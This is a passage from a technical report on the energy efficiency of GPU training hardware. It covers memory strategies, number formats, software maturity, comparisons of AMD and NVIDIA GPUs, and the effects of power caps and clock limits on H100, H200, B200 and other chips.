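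*Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of models for robots and other physical systems, describes a more selective approach. The training software keeps the activations that would take the most arithmetic to recompute per byte of memory they occupy. The output of the attention step is a good candidate because it is fairly small but takes a lot of arithmetic to compute, especially for long sequences.

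Recomputation can make one GPU use more energy than another with the same rated speed and power. In the earlier example of a job with 10²² operations, the H100 and H200 each used 4,900 kWh. If the H100 had to recompute all activations and the H200 had enough memory to keep them, the H100 would do a third more arithmetic at the same speed and power, raising its energy use to about 6,500 kWh.

The memory that recomputation frees can sometimes improve training efficiency by more than the extra arithmetic reduces it. Go and colleagues found that recomputation on its own made training less efficient for every model they tried. But for Mixtral-8x22B, a language model with 141 billion parameters, it freed enough memory to divide the model among H200s in a way that kept more of the communication inside each server. Training was then more than twice as efficient as with the best arrangement without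 recomputation.

### Moving data off the GPU

Developers can also keep some of the training data structures in the main processor's memory, which is usually larger and slower than the GPU's. Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips*, tested this on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor to a GPU of the H100's generation. They trained three models that take both video and text, and moved the optimizer's data to the processor's memory. Most of the transfers ran while the GPU was calculating. This freed enough GPU memory to double the batch size on each GPU.

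| Model size (parameters) | GPUs | Change in energy | Change in time | Change in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4 | −7% | −9% | +7.5% |
| 32 billion | 16 | −7% | −14% | −4.8% |
| 72 billion | 32 | −13% | −21% | +0.8% |

Offloading seems to have saved energy, but the reported figures are not fully consistent. Ahmed and colleagues write that the runs they compared did the same total arithmetic. If so, the runs that used less energy should have done more operations per joule, yet the 32-billion-parameter model did fewer per joule with offloading. Multiplying the reported speeds by the reported times suggests that the offloaded runs did about 5–16% fewer operations in total, which could account for most of the saving. It is safer to conclude that offloading used little or no extra energy on this hardware.

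Moving activations instead of the optimizer's data gave better results. Operations per joule rose for all three models, by 4% for the smallest, 1% for the middle one and 17% for the largest.

These results may not apply to ordinary H100 servers, where the GPU is more likely to wait for data because its connection to the CPU is slower. The GH200's CPU and GPU exchange up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the PCIe connection in most servers carries about 64.

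The extra energy used by offloading also depends on how often the GPU needs the offloaded data. It needs the optimizer's data once per training step but the parameters throughout. This report's only measurement of offloading parameters comes from running trained models, not training them. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models too large for a GH200's GPU memory used 1.8–7.2 times as much energy per token as models that fitted. The larger models used more energy per token because they ran at only 4–22% of the speed, while GPU power fell only to 200–250 watts.

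### Splitting the model across GPUs

The remaining option is to divide the model among several GPUs. If the connections between them are fast, the extra communication can add very little to energy use. Ahmed and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three ways: dividing only the optimizer's data among the GPUs, dividing the gradients as well, and dividing the parameters too. Energy use per server differed by less than 6%, even though dividing all three left room for sequences twice as long.

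Larger memory helps most when communication is slow. Go and colleagues compared 64 H100s, each with 80 GB of memory, with 32 H200s. The two clusters had similar total memory, but the H100s filled eight servers and the H200s four, so more of the H100s' traffic crossed the network. For GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Mixtral-8x22B, the H200s used less energy per token in several configurations, but only when the way the model was split across GPUs suited the network.

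The H100 cluster finished sooner and used less energy on smaller models that spent most of their time on arithmetic, including Llama 3 70B. Go and colleagues attribute this to the cluster's greater total computing power. That explains the speed but not the lower energy use, since twice as many GPUs would normally draw about twice the power.

### Larger memory in the B200 and B300

The clearest evidence that the B200's larger memory saves energy comes from running trained models. Chung and colleagues ran GPT OSS 120B, a language model with about 120 billion parameters, on one and two GPUs. One 80 GB H100 had room for only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below that of one H100. A single B200 could handle 3,072 requests, so adding a second only increased energy use.

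Training would probably gain less from the same increase in memory, because it already processes many tokens together and often cannot use much larger batches without losing accuracy.

Zand and colleagues report a small test of memory capacity in training, using Pangu-Weather, the weather model on which the B300 did badly earlier. With 16 examples per batch, the model ran out of memory on two B200s, which have 192 GB each, but fitted on two B300s, which have 288 GB each. These runs have no power readings, so the table lists GPU time calculated from the measured speeds.

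| GPUs | Examples per second | GPU-seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Two B200s | Out of memory | – |
| Two B300s | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Four B300s | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Four B200s | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Fitting the model on two B300s instead of four cut GPU time per example by 43%, because the two extra GPUs added little speed. But four B200s still needed a third less GPU time than two B300s, so the B300s would have used less energy only if each drew less than two thirds of a B200's power.

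## Software and number formats

A GPU's fastest arithmetic units accept only certain number formats, and a training run uses those units only if its software has routines written for them. The choice of GPU therefore determines which formats and fast routines a developer can use. The A100 has no units for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the 8-bit methods that speed up training on an H100 help little on an A100. An H100 gets no benefit from its 8-bit units when it runs 16-bit code.

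### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some fraction bits. The exponent sets the range of sizes a format can cover, and the fraction sets how close together neighbouring values are.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | First NVIDIA data-centre GPU with tensor cores for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | None |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | A100 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | V100 |
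| BF16 | 8 | 7 | A100 |
| FP8 (two versions) | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | H100 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | B200 |

FP32 is the ordinary 32-bit format, and GPUs normally process it in their slower general-purpose units. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested a software method that splits each 32-bit number into 16-bit pieces and multiplies them in the faster tensor cores of a GB200. For matrices of size 2,048 or larger, the method did about 40% more work per joule than the ordinary 32-bit units, because it drew more power but finished in less than half the time. Developers can turn it on with a single setting.

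According to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), the A100 introduced TF32. This format has the same range as FP32 but a shorter fraction. Each number still takes up 32 bits in memory, so TF32 reduces the work of multiplication but not the amount of data moved.

The 16-bit formats save on both. FP16 has a narrow range, so values much smaller than 0.00000006, including some gradients, become zero. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards. BF16 has the range of FP32 and rarely needs this step, but its values are further apart. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a parameter of 1 would leave it unchanged. Mixed-precision training usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters for this reason.

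With 8-bit numbers, a few unusually large values can make the rest less accurate. Suppose the largest number in a table is 1,000. Scaling the table to fit the more precise version of FP8, whose maximum is 448, would turn every number below about 0.002 into zero. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe how they avoided this while training a language model with 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090s, which are consumer Blackwell cards. They gave each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of parameters its own scale, so that one large value affected only values in the same group or block. They also left the attention step in 16-bit and stored the parameters in 16-bit or 32-bit. Across five model sizes, the validation loss (the model's error on text held back from training) was 0.0031–0.0039 higher than with BF16.

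FP4 has only 15 distinct values, from −6 to 6, so the scales matter even more. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, describe two versions. MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, and NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one for every 16. With the scales included, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports the longest 4-bit training run so far, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run until a small gap appeared late in training, and using higher precision for the last part of the run narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compared methods on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, found that some layers had to stay in higher precision to recover the accuracy. A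 "4-bit" training run therefore still does part of its arithmetic in larger formats, and it saves less energy than the peak 4-bit speed suggests.

### Software on a single card

López-Rauhut and colleagues measured the effect of these choices by training their vision transformer on the same RTX A6000 GPU throughout. The figures again cover the whole server, and the baseline was plain 32-bit training in PyTorch, the most common software framework for neural networks.

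| Change | Gain in images per joule | Energy saved per image |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 8% | 7% |
| TF32 | 63% | 39% |
| Mixed precision | 188% | 65% |
| Mixed precision with twice the batch size | 195% | 66% |
| Mixed precision, compilation and Flash attention | More than 300% | About 75% |

Speed rose more than efficiency did, because the server's processor used more power to supply images at the faster rate. The measurements don't show whether mixed precision changed how many passes through the data the model needed.

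The fourfold gain is larger than the roughly twofold gain from the Turing cards to the Ampere and Ada Lovelace cards. An A6000 running plain 32-bit code would therefore be about half as efficient as an older Turing card running its most efficient code.

López-Rauhut and colleagues also ran the same training on PyTorch versions from late 2020 to mid-2026. With all available optimisations on, efficiency rose by 27% between versions 1.7 and 1.13. Version 2.0 added compilation and Flash attention but made training 25% less efficient. Version 2.1 was 43% more efficient than 1.13, and version 2.2 added another 9%. Together, these updates roughly doubled the work the A6000 did per joule, about the same gain as moving from Turing to Ampere. After version 2.2, efficiency barely changed.

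Six years of software updates did not make plain 32-bit code more efficient, and they made code that relied on the default settings less efficient. Before version 1.12, PyTorch used the TF32 number format by default, which made its default settings about 85% more efficient than those of later versions. Its developers then turned TF32 off by default to favour accuracy. If one test used an older version of PyTorch, a comparison of two GPUs at default settings could therefore reflect a difference in number formats.

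### A year of software updates on the H100

Large clusters show the same effect. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis published results for training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 H100s. Between January and December 2024, updates to NVIDIA's software raised MFU on the same GPUs from 34% to 54% in 16-bit training and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit. NVIDIA's engineers had written faster kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, and reduced the number of processing blocks that the GPUs needed for exchanging data.

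Training in 16-bit precision took 37% less GPU time with the December software than with the January software. At constant power, that would save 37% of the energy, as much as the expected saving from replacing an H100 with a B200, based on their data sheets. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller because busier GPUs draw more power.

The date of a test can therefore change a comparison's result. If an A100 had trained the same model at a steady 50% MFU and both GPUs had drawn their rated power, the A100 would have used about 1.2 times as much energy as the H100 in January and almost 2 times as much in December. Gains from software also tend to slow as it matures. Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement for the much smaller Llama 3 8B between November 2024 and April 2025.

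Patel and Nishball estimate that training with the December software uses 3.63 joules per token in 16-bit and 2.46 in 8-bit. At those rates, GPT-3's original 300 billion training tokens would take about 303 MWh in 16-bit and 205 MWh in 8-bit. They estimated the power of the whole cluster, including processors, networking and storage, rather than metering it, and multiplied it by the PUE of a typical rented data centre.

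The 32% saving seems to reflect only the difference in speed, because the estimate appears to assume the same power for both formats. GPT-3 takes about 1.05 trillion operations per token, so based on the MFU figures, each H100 trained roughly 510 tokens per second in 16-bit and 745 in 8-bit. Multiplying these speeds by the joules per token gives about 1,800 watts per GPU in both cases. If 8-bit arithmetic changes the power draw, the true saving is different.

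### Energy savings from 8-bit and 4-bit training

The H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, but GPT-3 trained only about 1.46 times as fast in 8-bit. One reason is that part of the work stays in 16-bit. If the 8-bit part runs at twice the speed, the most that training can speed up is:

speed-up limit = 1 ÷ (share in 16-bit + share in 8-bit ÷ 2)

In the training run by Luo and colleagues, 72% of the operations were in 8-bit, which limits the possible speed-up to 1.56 times. The measured speed-up was 1.36 times for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Converting numbers to 8-bit takes time, and faster arithmetic leaves the chip waiting more often for data from memory.

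Larger models usually gain more from 8-bit training because large matrix multiplications make up a bigger share of their work. *LLMQ* (2025), which covers training on consumer GPUs, runs 91% of a 7-billion-parameter model's operations in 8-bit. This limits the possible speed-up to 1.83 times, and the measured speed-up reached about 1.5 times for large enough models. Small models gained less because of overheads. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) found smaller gains, with training time falling by 7–22% for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed.

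The formula also suggests that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit would help less than moving from 16-bit to 8-bit. If the same 72% of operations ran at four times the 16-bit speed, the limit on the speedup would rise from 1.56 to 2.17, a further gain of at most 39%. The limit is higher on some GPUs, such as the RTX 5090, where 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 8-bit, according to Luo and colleagues' list of peak speeds. On the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card, it is only twice as fast. NVIDIA restricts the RTX 5090's tensor cores to half speed when they add up results in 32-bit, which lowers the card's 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. A 4-bit method could therefore change which of these two cards uses less energy for a job.

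Published studies of 8-bit and 4-bit training on Blackwell mostly report speed and accuracy, not measured energy. If power draw stayed the same, the 1.36-fold speed-up on the RTX 5090 would cut energy per token by 26%.

Measurements of trained models in use suggest savings of a similar size, though they are only weak evidence about training. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit models. The 8-bit versions used 31% less GPU energy on the RTX PRO 6000, 16% less on the RTX 5090 and 21% less on eight H100s. The savings can reverse when the GPU is lightly loaded. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models could use up to 56% more energy than 16-bit ones when serving only 8–16 requests at a time.

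Lower-precision formats may not speed up training, even on new hardware. When Zand and colleagues trained the weather model Pangu-Weather on eight B300s, 8-bit was no faster than BF16, and both were slightly slower than TF32. On eight B200s, BF16 was 1.5 times as fast as TF32. Zand and colleagues attribute the poor 8-bit result on the B300s to immature software.

At least one study has compared the energy efficiency of Blackwell and the previous generation in 16-bit mixed precision. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report that the B200 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1.55 times as fast as the H200, with 32% better energy efficiency. Based on the data sheets, the expected gain in efficiency was 60%. The result needs repeating because the same paper gives a 16-bit speed for the H200 about 50% above the chip's dense peak.

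### AMD against NVIDIA

By their specifications, AMD's MI300X has 1.3 times the H100's peak 16-bit speed and does 24% more operations per joule. In tests by Mayr and colleagues (*AI Application Benchmarking*), the MI300X's speed depended heavily on the AI model. The table compares each GPU at its highest power limit, 700 watts for the H100 and 750 for the MI300X.

| Model | H100 | MI300X | MI300X relative to H100 |
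|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2 (images per second) | 43.3 | 48.9 | 1.13× |
| ResNet-50 (images per second) | 1,479 | 1,525 | 1.03× |
| ViT-L (images per second) | 306 | 207 | 0.68× |
| Llama 3 8B (tokens per second) | 30,271 | 16,843 | 0.56× |

The MI300X was slightly faster on two models but much slower on the two transformers. If both GPUs drew power at their full limits, the MI300X would have used 1.9 times as much energy per token on Llama as the other. Mayr and colleagues measured GPU power and found that the MI300X was the least energy-efficient overall of the three GPUs they tested.

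They blame software problems, including the lack of AMD-specific routines in a library that speeds up attention. AMD's software sometimes needed 15 minutes to start a training run. Separately, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites independent benchmarks in which the MI300X was slower than the H100 and reached about 620 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than half its advertised 1,307 trillion.

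But the experiment by Mayr and colleagues may have compared different number formats. They acknowledge that frameworks such as PyTorch Lightning often choose more conservative formats by default on AMD GPUs, and that they had no time to test how much this mattered. The H100 was 1.8 times as fast as the MI300X on Llama. A difference in format could explain that whole gap, since mixed precision was about 1.8 times as efficient as TF32 on the RTX A6000, but nothing shows that it did. Format was probably not the only problem, because the independent benchmarks also found low speeds in 16-bit.

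Later results show how far better software can close the gap. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared AMD's newer MI350X with the B200 on ten recommendation models that Meta uses in its products. With equal GPU counts and batch sizes, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's speed, ranging from 82% to 130%. Meta and AMD did the work, so AMD had an interest in the outcome, but the B200 software had received at least as much tuning over the years.

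Code translated directly from NVIDIA's platform had been much slower. On one model, better kernels and a training set-up that used the MI350X's larger memory made training 1.5 times as fast. In another case, an attention routine took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. Many threads were updating the same numbers, and the MI350X handles this slowly because it consists of several smaller chips. An AI coding agent rewrote the routine to avoid the conflict, which cut its time from 32 to 14 milliseconds. The routine then ran 15–20% faster than on the B200, and the whole training run sped up by 25%.

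Some of the remaining differences come from the hardware. The MI350X has no TF32 units and replaces each TF32 matrix multiplication with three in BF16. Zhang and colleagues give this as the main reason for the MI350X's worst result, 18% below the B200. A developer who moved that model to BF16 could probably remove much of the difference, if the model remained accurate enough.

The MI350X and B200 trained at about the same speed, but Meta limited the MI350X to 1,000 watts and the B200 to 750 so that air could cool both. If each GPU drew its limit, the MI350X would use about 32% more energy for the same training. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the B200 does more work per watt but give no measured energy. The ratio may also differ for B200s running at their standard 1,000 watts.

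### Comparing GPUs when the software differs

Running identical code in the same number format on two GPUs shows how they compare for someone who can't change that code. It may be a poor measure of the chips themselves, because the code may have been tuned for only one of them. For someone deciding what to buy, a more useful test runs each GPU with its best format, batch size and routines, tunes both with similar effort, and requires the same final accuracy.

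The fastest format can differ even between closely related chips. When Zand and colleagues ran the trained image classifier EfficientNet-B4, FP16 was 21–27% faster than BF16 on the B200, but BF16 was about 14% faster on the B300. Using the same format on both GPUs would have slowed one of them.

If the formats lead to different accuracy, the comparison has to include the extra training needed to make up the difference. Luo and colleagues estimated that their 8-bit training lost as much accuracy as a 2% cut in computation would have. Correcting for this reduced the speed-up only from 1.36 to 1.34. A method with the same initial speed-up that needed 40% more training to reach the same accuracy would have saved no time.

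Exact software versions matter most for new GPUs. Zand and colleagues ran already trained language models on two servers with identical B300s. One server took 2.1 times as long to produce its first token because it used a development version of the software. They recommend testing on two independently run systems or recording the exact version of every software component. Energy tests should also measure power in each format, since a faster routine may draw more power. A result from a GPU's first year is worth repeating after major software updates, as the H100's improvement during 2024 shows.

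## Power caps and clock speed

A comparison of two GPUs also depends on their power settings. Every GPU can run at many clock speeds (cycles per second), and the energy it uses per operation varies with the speed. An operator can limit the clock speed directly or set a power cap, a limit in watts that the GPU stays within by slowing its clock. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports that users cannot set the voltage, and that a GPU left on its automatic setting runs at the highest clock speed its power and temperature limits allow. This setting is the fastest but often not the most energy-efficient.

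### Why the last bit of speed costs the most

As noted earlier, the energy of each transistor switch grows with the square of the voltage. A chip's switching power therefore depends on both voltage and clock speed:

switching power ≈ constant × voltage² × clock speed

The constant depends on how much circuitry the job keeps switching, which the data can affect. Ujeniya and colleagues found differences of up to 100 watts between tests on random numbers and tests on constant ones, because random numbers make transistors switch more often.

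Transistors need a higher voltage to switch reliably at a higher clock speed. If a 10% faster clock needs 5% more voltage, switching power rises by 21%.

Fixed power works in the opposite direction, because a slower job draws it for longer. If the job's speed is proportional to the clock speed, dividing total power by clock speed gives:

energy per operation ∝ fixed power ÷ clock speed + constant × voltage²

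As a GPU's clock speed increases, the work it does per joule rises to a peak and then falls. At low speeds, fixed power accounts for most of the energy use, so running faster saves energy. At high speeds, running faster uses more energy because the voltage rises.

The table shows this for an imaginary GPU that draws 150 watts of fixed power and 550 watts of switching power at full speed. Its voltage cannot fall below 75% of the maximum.

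| Clock speed | Voltage | Power (W) | Time for the job | Energy for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 700 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 92% | 569 | 111% | 90% |
| 80% | 85% | 468 | 125% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 336 | 167% | 80% |
| 40% | 75% | 274 | 250% | 98% |
| 20% | 75% | 212 | 500% | 151% |

Slowing the clock from 100% to 80% saves 16% of the energy, but slowing it further to 60% saves only another 4 percentage points. Below 60%, the voltage can't fall any further, and the longer running time makes energy use rise again.

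Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, fitted a similar curve to four types of NVIDIA GPU, including the A100, H100 and H200. They ran molecular simulations and a stress test, not AI training. Power rose in a straight line up to a transition frequency fₜ, and faster above it:

power = W₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − fₜ)²

Here f is the clock speed, W₀ is the fixed power, and a₁ and a₂ describe how power grows with clock speed. Dividing f by this power and setting the derivative to zero gives the most efficient clock speed:

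best f = √(fₜ² + W₀ ÷ a₂)

Afzal and colleagues use a shorter approximation that leaves out fₜ². The a₁ term drops out because it adds the same energy per operation at every clock speed. A GPU with more fixed power should run at a higher clock speed, and one whose power rises more steeply with clock speed should run at a lower speed.

### Measured curves for the H100, H200 and MI300X

In *AI Application Benchmarking*, Mayr and colleagues tested AI training at GPU power caps from 200 to 700 watts, in steps of 100, and also tested the MI300X at its maximum of 750 watts. They measured only the GPUs' power and added a constant 100 watts per server for everything else, which is 25 watts for each of its four GPUs.

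The table gives their speeds for training Llama 3 8B. The energy column is based on each GPU drawing exactly its cap plus those 25 watts. One millijoule (mJ) is a thousandth of a joule.

| GPU | Power cap (W) | Tokens per second | Share of full speed | Energy per token (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 200 | 9,699 | 32% | 23.2 |
| H100 | 400 | 24,853 | 82% | 17.1 |
| H100 | 700 | 30,271 | 100% | 24.0 |
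| H200 | 200 | 8,915 | 26% | 25.2 |
| H200 | 400 | 22,286 | 65% | 19.1 |
| H200 | 500 | 28,339 | 83% | 18.5 |
| H200 | 600 | 31,587 | 93% | 19.8 |
| H200 | 700 | 34,107 | 100% | 21.3 |
| MI300X | 400 | 13,120 | 78% | 32.4 |
| MI300X | 750 | 16,843 | 100% | 46.0 |

The H100 was most efficient at 400 watts, where it used 29% less energy per token than at 700 watts and took 22% longer. The H200 was most efficient at 500 watts and saved 13%. At 200 watts, the H100 used almost as much energy per token as at full power and took three times as long.

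These savings may be somewhat too high, because a GPU with a 700-watt limit doesn't always draw 700 watts. If the H100 drew 600 watts under that limit, capping it at 400 would save 17% instead of 29%. Results for the image classifier ViT-L show some sign of this problem. If the H100 always drew exactly its cap, its best setting for this model would be 300 watts, but Mayr and colleagues report 400.

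The best cap also depends on the model. On the H100, it was 300 watts for ResNet-50 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. With that cap, ResNet-50 trained at 89% of the speed it reached at 700 watts.

The MI300X gained less from power capping on the image models. Lowering its cap from 750 to 400 watts made training about 39% slower and saved only about 10% of the energy per image. Mayr and colleagues found that its memory clock also changed with the cap, which probably affected the result. At caps below 400 watts, the GPU drew more power than the cap allowed, so those results are unreliable. On Stable Diffusion, for instance, it appeared to be the fastest of the three GPUs at a 200-watt cap, but it drew more than 200 watts.

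### How a cap can change which GPU wins

The H200 is faster than the H100 at full power on all four models, but the H100 is faster under a tight power cap. The table shows the H200's speed divided by the H100's at the same cap.

| Power cap (W) | ResNet-50 | Stable Diffusion v2 | ViT-L | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 700 | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.13 |

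With both GPUs at the default 700 watts, the H200 had an 11% energy advantage over the H100 on Llama. With each GPU at its most energy-efficient power cap, the H100 would use 8% less energy than the H200, although the H200 would still be 14% faster. Which GPU uses less energy therefore depends on whether the power caps are tuned.

In matrix-multiplication tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, the H200's memory left less power for its arithmetic units, which helps explain the reversal. The team ran the multiplications 50 times on each GPU at each power cap. The memory clock stayed the same at every cap, so the GPUs could save power only by slowing their arithmetic units. Memory power levelled off at 100–110 watts on the H100 but kept rising with the cap on the H200.

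These multiplications used 64-bit numbers, which AI training rarely needs, but they show how a GPU divides limited power. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 watts made both GPUs much faster. Between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts added only about 10% to their speed.

In their memory-bandwidth test, by contrast, the H100 kept its full bandwidth even with a 200-watt cap, while the H200 lost bandwidth at caps of 300 watts and below. At the 200-watt cap, the H200's arithmetic units slowed to 345 megahertz, their lowest speed, and the GPU still drew about 250 watts. The H200 nevertheless did more work per joule than the H100 at every cap because it moved so much more data.

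ViT-L training fell between these extremes. The H100 was faster below 400 watts and the H200 was faster above that, much as Mayr and colleagues found. Memory power was almost the same on both GPUs here, so it cannot fully explain why the H200 slowed down more under a tight cap.

A cluster may already have a power cap. Afzal and colleagues note that the H100s and H200s in the Erlangen cluster they used are capped at 500 watts by default. A carbon calculator that assumes 700 watts per GPU would overestimate the GPUs' energy use there by at least 40%.

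### Older GPUs and workstation cards

Capping power saves much less energy on some cards than on others. López-Rauhut and colleagues tested caps in 20-watt steps on their desktop and workstation cards. The best cap made the RTX A6000 and RTX 5000 Ada only 4–5% more efficient. They compare this with a gain of up to 45% for the H100 in Mayr and colleagues' ViT training.

Part of the gap arises because their wall meter measured the whole server. Adding 150 watts per GPU to the H100 figures, instead of 25, would reduce the gain on ViT-L at 400 watts from about 44% to 31%. That is still far above 5%, so the GPUs themselves must respond differently. Low power ratings don't fully explain the gap either, because the Turing and Pascal cards had lower ratings (180–250 watts) than the A6000 (300 watts) but gained more from capping. If a server keeps its RTX 2080 Ti for six years, the figures from López-Rauhut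 and colleagues imply that training without a cap would use about 17% more electricity.

Power caps were already known to save energy on data-centre GPUs before the H100 tests. In *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024), Zhao, Samsi and colleagues studied caps on the V100s of an MIT supercomputer. A 200-watt cap reduced training energy by about 15% for the language model BERT, 10% for ResNet-50 and 15–20% for DimeNet, a model that works on graphs. Training slowed by less than 5% in each case.

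A 100-watt cap made training 30–40% slower. Zhao and colleagues report that it cut energy use by 40–60%, but the upper end of that range seems too high. If a V100 went from its full 250 watts to 100 and lost 30% of its speed, it would use 43% less energy. The 60% figure matches the drop in power, which doesn't account for the longer training time.

Zhao and colleagues also compared 19,676 jobs that ran under a power cap with about 103,500 that did not. The capped jobs drew about 10 watts less on average, but only about 5 watts less after adjusting for differences between the jobs. A small effect is expected because the average job drew only 70 watts, well below the cap of 60% of full power, and a cap has no effect on a GPU that never reaches it. They did not measure whether total energy use fell, and they warn that users might respond to slower jobs by requesting more GPUs.

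### Limiting the clock instead

Limiting the clock speed saves energy even when a job stays below any reasonable power cap. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on four A100s, which have a normal maximum clock speed of 1,410 megahertz. At 1,170 megahertz, the GPUs used 22% less energy and took 18% longer. At 1,290 megahertz, they used 9% less energy and took 5% longer.

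A GPU can also use less energy at a fixed clock speed than under a power cap that gives the same average speed. Wu and colleagues proved this, assuming that run time depends only on the average clock speed. A GPU at its power limit keeps speeding up and slowing down. Because power rises faster than clock speed, it uses more extra energy in the fast periods than it saves in the slow ones. If the imaginary GPU from earlier spent half its time at 80% of full speed and half at 100%, it would use about 4% more switching energy than at a steady 90%.

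Afzal and colleagues likewise found that lower clock speeds usually saved more energy than power caps, especially for programs that drew much less than the GPU's rated power. Ujeniya and colleagues cite earlier work on NVIDIA's Volta GPUs that found power caps more reliable. The better method may therefore depend on the GPU and the program.

Some GPUs can slow down without delaying the run, because they would otherwise finish early and wait for data or for other GPUs. Braga and colleagues built software that detects these waits and adjusts each GPU's clock separately. On a single server, it improved energy efficiency by 17% on average across 12 models and slowed training by 4%. The efficiency figure, like their results for Llama, covers only the GPUs' energy.

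### When capping saves energy for the whole server

A slower run keeps the processors, memory, fans and network cards on for longer. Capping saves energy overall only if the power of the whole server falls by a larger percentage than its speed. If the rest of the server draws R watts per GPU and its power stays constant, this means:

R < (s × P_full − P_cap) ÷ (1 − s)

P_full and P_cap are the GPU's power draw without and with the cap, and s is the fraction of its full speed that the GPU keeps under the cap. For the H100 on Llama, s is 0.82, so a 400-watt cap saves energy if the rest of the server draws less than about 980 watts per GPU. If the uncapped H100 drew only 600 watts, that threshold would be about 520 watts. For the H200 with a 500-watt cap, the threshold is about 480 watts.

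Server power well below these limits still reduces the saving from capping. If the rest of the server draws 300 watts per GPU, capping would save 15% on the H100 and 4% on the H200. Both GPUs would then use about 28.2 millijoules per token at these caps, eliminating the H100's energy advantage.

In a run on several GPUs, R should include the GPUs that have to wait for the capped one. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that slowing one phase of such training can keep the waiting GPUs drawing power for longer, so it counts the energy of every GPU reserved for the job, including idle ones.

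*Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, by Ding, Antepara and colleagues, measured whole servers with four A100s. The other components in each server can draw up to 740 watts, or 185 per GPU. The best cap was 250 watts per GPU for training a GPT-3-style language model with 5 billion parameters, and 150 watts for DeepCAM, which learns to recognise extreme weather. DeepCAM depends more on memory bandwidth, so slower arithmetic delays it less. The saving on the language model may be small, because the paper's conclusion lists it among the programs that run most efficiently at the default setting.

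Braga and colleagues measured a 22% saving for A100 GPUs. If each GPU drew 400 watts at full speed, including the same 185 watts would reduce the saving to about 9% for the whole server.

For Blackwell GPUs, the evidence on whole-system energy comes from running trained models rather than training them. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), lowering the power cap from 400 to 300 watts made a model answering one request at a time about three times slower and multiplied its energy use per token by 2.5. When the model served four requests per second, the same change reduced energy use by 4%. The effect of a cap on the same GPU therefore depends on the job, and a cap that suits one can be very wasteful for another.

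Even when capping saves energy, the job uses expensive hardware for longer. In the earlier example of a job with 10²² operations, the H100s needed 7,000 GPU-hours and 4,900 kWh. With a 400-watt cap and the same loss of speed as on Llama, they would need about 8,500 GPU-hours and 3,400 kWh. Each extra GPU-hour would save about 1 kWh, worth about 10 cents at the electricity price Ding and colleagues use. An hour on an H100 is worth far more.

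Power caps can increase total training speed when a data centre has room for more GPUs but no more electricity. If other equipment uses 300 watts per GPU, the power needed for 700 uncapped H100s could run 1,000 capped at 400 watts. Together, the capped GPUs would do about 17% more training per hour, but the data centre would need 43% more GPUs.

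## The rest of the server, and cooling

The calculations on power caps treated the rest of the server as a fixed load, such as 300 watts per GPU. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) measured the power used by two eight-GPU H100 servers and by the GPUs inside them. The rest of the server used about 180–360 watts per GPU, depending on the cooling system and the model. In the air-cooled server, this was 39–47% of the total power.

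The processors (CPUs) take part of it. They prepare the training data and tell the GPUs what to run next. System memory holds data on its way to the GPUs, storage drives supply it, and network cards link the server to others. Fans carry away the heat from all of these parts. Most of them draw power for as long as the run lasts, so a faster GPU saves some of their energy simply by finishing sooner. If R is the power of the rest of the server per GPU, and stays the same for both GPUs, then:

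old energy ÷ new energy = speed-up × (old GPU power + R) ÷ (new GPU power + R)

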